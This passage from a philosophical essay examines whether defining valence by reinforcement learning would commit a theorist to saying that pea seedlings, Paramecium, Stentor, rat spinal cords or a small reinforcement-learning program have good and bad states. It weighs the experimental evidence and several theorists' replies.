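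Being a program does not settle the question either. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of 67 experts by Caviola and Saad, the median estimate was a 90% probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. These experts were not judging a program with two actions, so someone can accept their estimate and still be sure that this program feels nothing. The intuition that it has no desires is weaker. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises the possibility that some existing AI systems have moral standing, if a thin kind of desire that doesn't require consciousness is enough for it.

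### Comparing the cases

In the table, "loosest" means the definition that requires only Pavlovian conditioning, and "strict" means Rolls's, Prinz's and Schroeder's definitions. The last column is about felt valence. Confidence is lower in every row if the question is whether the thing has an unfelt state that marks something as good or bad.

| Case | Does it meet the definition? | Are the facts secure? | Is felt valence clearly absent? |
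|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conditioned cell | Yes, whichever one the critic likes | Nothing to check, but weak evidence about what valence is in nature | Yes if simple, less so as the critic adds abilities |
| Habituation in *Stentor*, *Mimosa* and slime moulds | No | Strong for *Stentor*, weaker for the others | Yes, for most people |
| Pea seedlings | Loosest only | No: one positive study and a failed replication | Yes, for most people |
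| *Paramecium*, vibration and shock | Loosest only | Partly: good controls, one laboratory | Yes, for most people |
| Amoebae, and *Stentor* with paired taps | Loosest, if the cells linked the stimuli | No: key controls missing or not reported | Yes, for most people |
| Rat spinal cord | Loosest; doubtful for strict | Yes | Mostly, with a long history of dissent |
| Small reinforcement-learning program | Strict, if its states represent anything | Yes | Yes for most people; Tomasik disagrees |

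The spinal cord is the best real counterexample to the loosest definition. Several laboratories have shown that it learns, and the evidence includes everything that the critic hoped to find in the pea, including the unpaired control. A defender might object that "pleasant" and "unpleasant" apply to whole animals, and the cord is only a part of one. That may be right, but the loosest definition doesn't mention whole animals, so it would have to be changed to exclude the cord.

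However, no living thing in the table clearly meets the strict definitions. The program meets them, or comes as close as the theorist's view of representation allows, so it gives a critic of Prinz or Schroeder a better starting point than peas do.

The candidates differ little in the final column. Large majorities of philosophers deny that plants are conscious, and large majorities have said the same of AI systems, though some disagree in each case. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, quoted in The Debrief, thinks the usual scepticism about nonhuman consciousness "may be too restrictive" and considers, among other possibilities, that all living things are conscious.

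Plants and cells have one advantage as counterexamples. A defender can dismiss the cord as a fragment and the program as an artefact with no welfare of its own, but a *Paramecium* is a complete organism that evolved, feeds, and can come to harm. A *Paramecium* that learned from reward would also be a problem for Carruthers, who can ignore the program. It would be a more direct objection than the program, because it need not also satisfy global workspace theory or any other account of the mind.

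The ideal counterexample would be a single cell that learned an arbitrary act because the act brought it food, shown with a yoked control in more than one laboratory. Armus's group came closest to looking for one, but its *Paramecium* did not learn. Until someone succeeds, the strongest case against the strict definitions is a computer program, which also learns without neurons.

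## How can a reinforcement theorist reply?

Even if a better experiment showed that peas learn, a theorist who defines valence by reinforcement would have three replies to the reductio. The theorist could require a richer kind of learning for valence, allow that an organism can have valence without feeling anything, or accept that plants and cells have feelings.

### Requiring richer learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how consciousness evolved, have described a demanding kind of learning that they call unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give it five features:

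- The animal can learn about a compound cue, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a certain smell.
- The cue can be new to the animal and trigger no reflex.
- One learned cue can train another, which is called second-order conditioning. If a dog has learned that a bell means food, and a light then comes before the bell without any food, the dog may start to salivate at the light.
- The cue can end before the food or shock arrives, which is called trace conditioning.
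- The value of a cue or an action can change quickly. If the food becomes worthless, the animal soon adjusts.

The learning is "unlimited" in that no animal could live long enough to form all the possible associations. An earlier paper, *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, calls the number of these associations practically limitless. If cues differed in only 20 features, each either present or absent, there would be more than a million patterns. An animal that met a new pattern every minute would need about two years to meet them all.

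By this standard, the results reported for organisms without neurons are modest, even if they are all genuine:

| Feature | Pea (breeze and light) | *Paramecium* (vibration and shock) | *Stentor* (weak and strong taps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound cue | No | No | No |
| New cue that triggers no reflex | Apparently, from the pilot | Doubtful | No |
| Second-order conditioning | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
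| Gap between cue and outcome | No, they overlapped | No, they overlapped | Yes, about a second |
| Values that change quickly | Not tested | Partly: responses faded without shocks and returned with them | Not tested |

The gap between the weak and strong taps in the *Stentor* experiment is less impressive than it looks. Trace conditioning matters to Ginsburg and Jablonka because it requires an animal to retain the cue after it ends. But a weak tap might slightly change a cell's membrane for a second, and the strong tap would then arrive before the change had worn off. The cell would have linked the two taps without anything like working memory.

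To meet the full standard, an experimenter could start with the two vibration frequencies that Hennessey and colleagues used on *Paramecium*. A shock would come a few seconds after a mixture of the two had stopped, but would not follow either frequency alone at the same overall strength. Next, the experimenter would present a third cue before the mixture, without shocks, to see whether the cell began to jerk at the third cue. Control cells would get the third cue and the mixture at unrelated times. Finally, the experimenter would change which vibration signalled the shock and see how quickly the same cell adjusted. Peas would need different equipment, because a seedling in a Y-shaped maze chooses an arm only once, so the experimenter can't test whether its choice would change.

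No animal has passed such a test either. Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compound cues in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but Birch and colleagues know of no experiment that combined them. They conjecture that most vertebrates have all these abilities, as do octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies.

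### A marker is not a definition

Ginsburg and Jablonka use unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness, not as a definition of valence. They model their approach on a proposal about the origin of life, which holds that anything that can found an endless line of varied descendants must be alive or depend on something alive, as viruses do. This ability is good evidence of life but doesn't define it, since a sterile mule is alive too. Similarly, if they are right, an animal capable of unlimited associative learning is conscious, but an animal without it may also be conscious.

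Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Sentience in plants: a green red herring?*, reject three arguments for plant sentience: that all living things are sentient, that the phloem (the tissue that carries sugar around a plant) closely resembles a nervous system, and that plants are the cognitive equals of sentient animals. Their model gives them a reason to find the case for plant sentience unconvincing. But it does not establish the critic's premise 6 in the reductio, that peas and cells feel nothing, because the marker can't show that any organism lacks feelings.

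A theorist who defined valence by the marker would face two problems. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in people, but nobody concludes that these patients no longer find anything pleasant or painful. Ginsburg and Jablonka suspect that sea slugs lack unlimited associative learning. If they are right, the definition would imply that a shock has no negative valence for a sea slug that has learned to withdraw from it.

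It would also get the order of explanation backwards. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, say that unlimited associative learning needs a dedicated subsystem that can assign valence to any combination of inputs. Valence is then part of what makes this learning possible, much as Carruthers holds. According to the 2020 paper, even classical conditioning needs some basic form of evaluation system. The theorist borrowed the richer standard to avoid premise 3, but this claim is close to that premise. If a conditioned *Paramecium* has a basic evaluation system, the theorist has to explain why its evaluations don't count as valence.

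### Does the higher standard have a reason behind it?

Unlimited associative learning has a justification as a test for consciousness. According to Birch and colleagues, each of its features draws on capacities that, taken together, most researchers would accept as enough for consciousness. To learn about a striped, buzzing insect, for example, an animal has to combine sight and sound into one object and pick it out from the background. Simple conditioning is too low a standard because people can be conditioned unconsciously. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, cites experiments in which people acquired fear responses to stimuli they did not consciously perceive.

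The standard also makes testable predictions. Flashing a second picture immediately after a first can hide the first from awareness. People should then be unable to learn about the hidden picture across a time gap or use it in second-order conditioning with compound cues, though they may still manage simpler conditioning. The same should hold for people with blindsight, who respond to things in part of their visual field without consciously seeing them. If either group managed one of these two kinds of learning without awareness, the standard would lose much of its support.

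Other researchers have more directly made their criterion stricter in response to a problem case. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt and colleagues assume that learning from reward and punishment goes with emotion, as it does in people. But because they knew that a rat's severed spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised, they require "high-capacity" learning, in which an animal learns a new behaviour that uses its whole body, such as walking to a lever and pressing it. They also give the reason that the rat is attracted to the food and is later motivated by the memory of it. But they exclude the severed cord mainly because they already believe that it isn't conscious.

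In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch discuss a similar problem with another test, whether an animal will put up with something harmful for a large enough benefit. The nematode worm *C. elegans* makes simple trade-offs of this kind through a mechanism that seems too simple for conscious experience. Brown and Birch therefore ask which trade-offs, and which underlying mechanisms, are better evidence of pain.

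Adjusting a test when it gives an implausible result is reasonable, just as a doctor might stop trusting a blood test that came back positive for healthy people. Adjusting a definition this way is riskier. If the theorist adds a condition whenever an organism they believe feels nothing, such as a pea plant, meets the definition, then the definition of valence is based on that belief rather than on the theory of learning.

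The theorist has a better reason to borrow only one feature, values that change quickly. If all a breeze can do is make a pea bend, calling the breeze "good" for the pea adds nothing to a description of the bending. But Jablonka and Ginsburg describe an animal for which the same thing can be good in one situation, bad in another and neutral in a third. To explain its behaviour, a researcher needs to know both what the thing is and what it is currently worth to the animal. This feature also fits Rolls's requirement that a reward be a goal, and the 2025 paper ties unlimited associative learning to actions an animal performs because it represents their outcomes as goals.

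A requirement of flexible value would exclude the pea, the *Paramecium* and the *Stentor* on present evidence, and for a reason related to value. It would not exclude the small reinforcement-learning program, which can update the worth of pellets in one step. Birch and colleagues answer such cases by arguing that a machine capable of open-ended learning would owe this ability to its conscious designers, so it would not show that the ability can first evolve without consciousness. A theorist defining valence can't use that answer, because if a certain kind of learning gives a state valence, it shouldn't matter who built the learner.

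### Valence without feeling

Prinz and Carruthers can avoid the problem by denying that states with valence always feel like something. People who doubt that plants are conscious often make a similar point about learning. Markel, whose replication of the pea experiment failed, writes that learning does not imply phenomenal consciousness, the kind that involves feeling. *Debunking a myth* calls the dispute over conditioning in peas irrelevant to plant consciousness for the same reason.

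These remarks help the theorist, but they don't all support unfelt valence. Mallatt and colleagues think valence is a matter of emotional feeling, and argue that conditioning can happen without it. In sea slugs, for example, changes in the connections between nerve cells are enough to explain simple conditioning. Mallatt and colleagues would therefore reject premise 3 (that conditioning always involves valence) but keep premise 5 (that valence is always felt), whereas Prinz rejects both.

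If valence can exist unfelt, it needs some connection with pleasure and pain, or the word no longer means much. *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare* (2021) defines negatively valenced states as those that would feel unpleasant if they were conscious. This works well for people, who can become aware of a previously unconscious fear and find it unpleasant. It is harder to apply to a *Stentor* that has just been tapped hard. Perhaps nothing in a *Stentor* could ever be conscious, in which case it is unclear what would determine how the state would have felt.

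The theorist could reply that a state's role in learning determines its valence, so a state that makes an organism avoid whatever led to it would feel bad if it were conscious. This turns the definition into a claim that researchers can test in people. If the theorist is right, people who learn to fear a picture without consciously seeing it should tend to find it unpleasant when they later see it clearly. If people's learning and feelings often conflicted, that would be a serious problem for the theory and a much stronger objection than any based on experiments with peas.

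In an animal, unfelt valence can explain why one experience changes many kinds of behaviour. A dog that has burned itself on a stove may keep away from the stove, refuse food beside it, and learn to push a door shut between itself and the kitchen. A state that marks the stove as bad accounts for all of these. The trained *Paramecium* jerked when the tube vibrated, and nobody reported any other change. If the cell is never conscious, saying that the vibration had acquired an unfelt negative valence explains no more than saying that it had come to trigger the jerk.

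Experimenters could also check whether the vibration made a trained *Paramecium* stop feeding. But the shock itself might do that, in which case the vibration might only be acting as a substitute for the shock. A better test would use cues for unrelated things. Suppose a cue for shock strengthened a cell's response to a cue for heat, and a cue for food weakened that response, though the cues had never been presented together during training. A common state that marks things as good or bad would easily explain these opposite effects, whereas general excitability would not.

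An experimenter could test whether the weak tap did anything to *Stentor* besides make it contract, and whether the breeze triggered a pea's other responses to light, such as unfolding its leaves. That result in the pea would show only that the breeze had become a substitute for light, so researchers would again need cues for something good and something bad.

In *Plant emotion revisited*, Forsman and Jussila (2026) offer a recent version of this reply for plants. They argue that plants have no brain and so do not feel, but have a signalling system that does the job of emotion. They call this system *emotus plantarum* and compare it to "core affect", a basic bodily state in people that varies in pleasantness and arousal. They propose that plants may be unable to learn without this system.

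Their evidence shows the danger of defining unfelt valence too loosely. They count stress responses, electrical signals, calcium signals and rhythms of growth as signs of the emotion system. All of these are well established in plants, so plants would count as having the system even if peas could not learn what a breeze predicts. They say researchers can test for the system by measuring electrical signals, among other things, but a botanist who thought these signals were ordinary physiology would expect the same measurements. A reinforcement theorist needs to be stricter and say what a plant without valence would do differently.

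### Accepting that cells feel

Someone who is sure that valence depends on reinforcement could deny premise 6 and accept that peas or cells have pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Some scientists already believe this, or something close to it, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with conditioning.

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška argued that every living cell is conscious. *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2021) summarizes their reasoning. An organism must respond to its surroundings to survive, and in Reber and Baluška's view it must be sentient to do so. A non-sentient organism would have been "an evolutionary dead-end", so they concluded that consciousness must be as old as life. They suggested that it might arise from structures such as excitable membranes, the protein fibres inside cells, and certain flexible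 proteins.

The weak step is the claim that responding requires sentience. Mallatt and colleagues object that Reber and Baluška treat cells as either rigid robots or conscious beings, when ordinary cell chemistry can be very flexible. As an example, they describe experiments in which cells found their way through mazes. The cells broke down the attractive chemical around them, which left more of it ahead than behind, and then followed this difference towards the source, even around corners. What looked like foresight came from a fairly simple process. (Finding a mechanism does not by itself rule out consciousness, since a dog's behaviour has mechanisms too, but it removes the argument that only consciousness could explain what the cells did.)

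They also argue that if all cells are conscious, every cell in the human body is conscious too. Brain injuries can diminish a person's consciousness, but losing cells elsewhere in the body does not. Reber answered that when the nervous system evolved, the body's cells transferred some of their consciousness to it while keeping their own. The evidence from injuries doesn't refute this, because a skin cell could have its own experience that the person never shares. That possibility makes the theory very hard to test, and Reber admitted that it was speculative.

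*Debunking a myth* says that cells are capable only of non-associative learning, such as habituation. That claim was too strong even when the article was published, given the 1979 experiment on *Paramecium*, but the article also holds that associative learning would not show consciousness. On the other side, Money thinks that recent research on single-celled organisms has encouraged Reber's ideas, and his examples include the conditioned amoebae. Yet on Reber and Baluška's theory, a *Paramecium* would be sentient even if it never learned anything.

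Jennings's remark that people would attribute pleasure and pain to a large amoeba, as they do to a dog, doesn't depend on learning either. Many people would probably say that an amoeba the size of a dog was hungry if they watched it chase its prey, lose it and go after it again.

Jennings's remark is about what people would say, and it may only show that they attribute feelings to moving things too readily. His comparison also leaves out what people know about anatomy. Dogs have brains built on the same plan as human brains, with many of the same chemicals, while the giant amoeba would have no nerves. Some observers might take back what they had said about its hunger once they learned this. Jennings did not think observation could establish whether an animal was conscious.

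The psychologist Washburn argued in *Excerpts from Washburn's The Evidence of Mind* that the lack of an objective sign of mind never proves that a mind is absent. If she was right, nobody can prove premise 6. But the critic's reductio still works if premise 6 is more believable than the definition it is meant to refute, and many people are more confident that a *Paramecium* feels no pleasure than they are of any theory of valence.

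### Accepting that plants feel

The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo are more cautious than Reber and Baluška. They claim only that researchers should not rule out plant sentience in advance. They argue that plants behave flexibly, that consciousness may help organisms do so, and that nobody knows that consciousness requires a brain.

Learning is one of ten abilities that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo review, and they concede that the evidence for it is mixed and needs independent replication. They also cite a more striking experiment in which researchers split the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a varying supply. When the constant supply was enough for the plant's needs, it grew more roots there. When it wasn't, the plant grew more roots in the other pot, where the supply might sometimes be enough.

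When peas take risks in where they grow their roots, it looks more like weighing good and bad than bending towards a fan does. But the plants might have inherited a rule for where to grow rather than learned one from reward. If so, any feeling involved would not come from reinforcement, and the example would not help a reinforcement theorist.

A study of wild strawberries comes closer to what the theorist needs. Latzel and Münzbergová grew the plants with nutrients in either lit or shaded patches of soil, then offered them both kinds of patch without the nutrients. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo cite the result as evidence that strawberries can associate nutrients with a level of light. Mallatt and colleagues examined the data and found the results much less consistent than this suggests. Plants trained in the light produced a greater weight of new growth in lit patches, but not more new shoots.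 Plants trained in the shade tended to show the reverse pattern between weight and number, though not quite significantly. A chemical meant to erase the memory had one significant effect, which was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

Anaesthetics stop *Mimosa* from folding its leaves and the Venus flytrap from snapping shut, and some researchers suggest that they may take away a plant's awareness, as they do a person's. But anaesthetics may stop plants from producing electrical signals, and a plant that relied on these signals to move would stop moving whether or not it had ever felt anything. Curare paralyses people without removing their awareness.

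The most direct opponents of plant sentience are Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues, who argued in 2019 that plants neither have consciousness nor need it. They think consciousness depends on a complex nervous system and brain, and that plants can manage with behaviour shaped by natural selection and the environment. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that assuming a brain is necessary begs the question. In *Plants don't think, they grow* (2019), Taiz also says that the pea experiments lacked sufficient controls. In *Experiment Rather Than Define*, a letter responding to Taiz's article, Maher complains that the article exaggerates the role of definitions. That is fair to the extent that no definition of learning can show what a pea will do in a maze. But an experiment on learning can't show that the pea feels anything unless something connects learning with feeling, and the two sides disagree about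 that connection.

The biologist Michael Levin says in IAI's *Michael Levin* that it is assumed rather than established that only brains have the machinery for memory and learning. The evidence for habituation in *Stentor* supports him on memory, but it does not support an inference from memory to feeling.

Calvo and Segundo-Ortin, in *Plant sentience revisited*, warn against double standards, and it would be unfair to accept a kind of evidence for bees but reject it for peas. Birch (2023), in *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity*, argues that equal standards count against plants. Animals also change how they grow in response to their surroundings, and nobody treats this as evidence of sentience, because sentience is a product of development and does not guide it. Octopuses have passed pain tests designed for mammals, and they have a plausible neural basis for sentience.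 Ten Cate (2023) questions whether plants even have the sophisticated cognitive processes on which the argument for their sentience relies.

Even if peas or cells do feel, a reinforcement definition of valence could still be wrong. Reber and Baluška hold that even an untrained *Paramecium* feels, which suggests that feeling does not depend on learning. Of the five approaches to consciousness that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo consider for plants, predictive processing is the closest to the reinforcement theorist's. It holds that an organism constantly corrects its predictions. But Schroeder's theory gives a role only to errors about how much reward will come, not to errors about where light will appear.

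Monica Gagliano's argument fits this reply best, because she infers that plants have feelings from the claim that they learn by association. A theorist who agreed with her would need the pea result to be real, and would also have to accept the same inference for rats' severed spinal cords, which learn by association too. A rat with a severed cord would then contain something below the injury that feels, apart from whatever the rat feels in its brain, and presumably so would a paralysed person.
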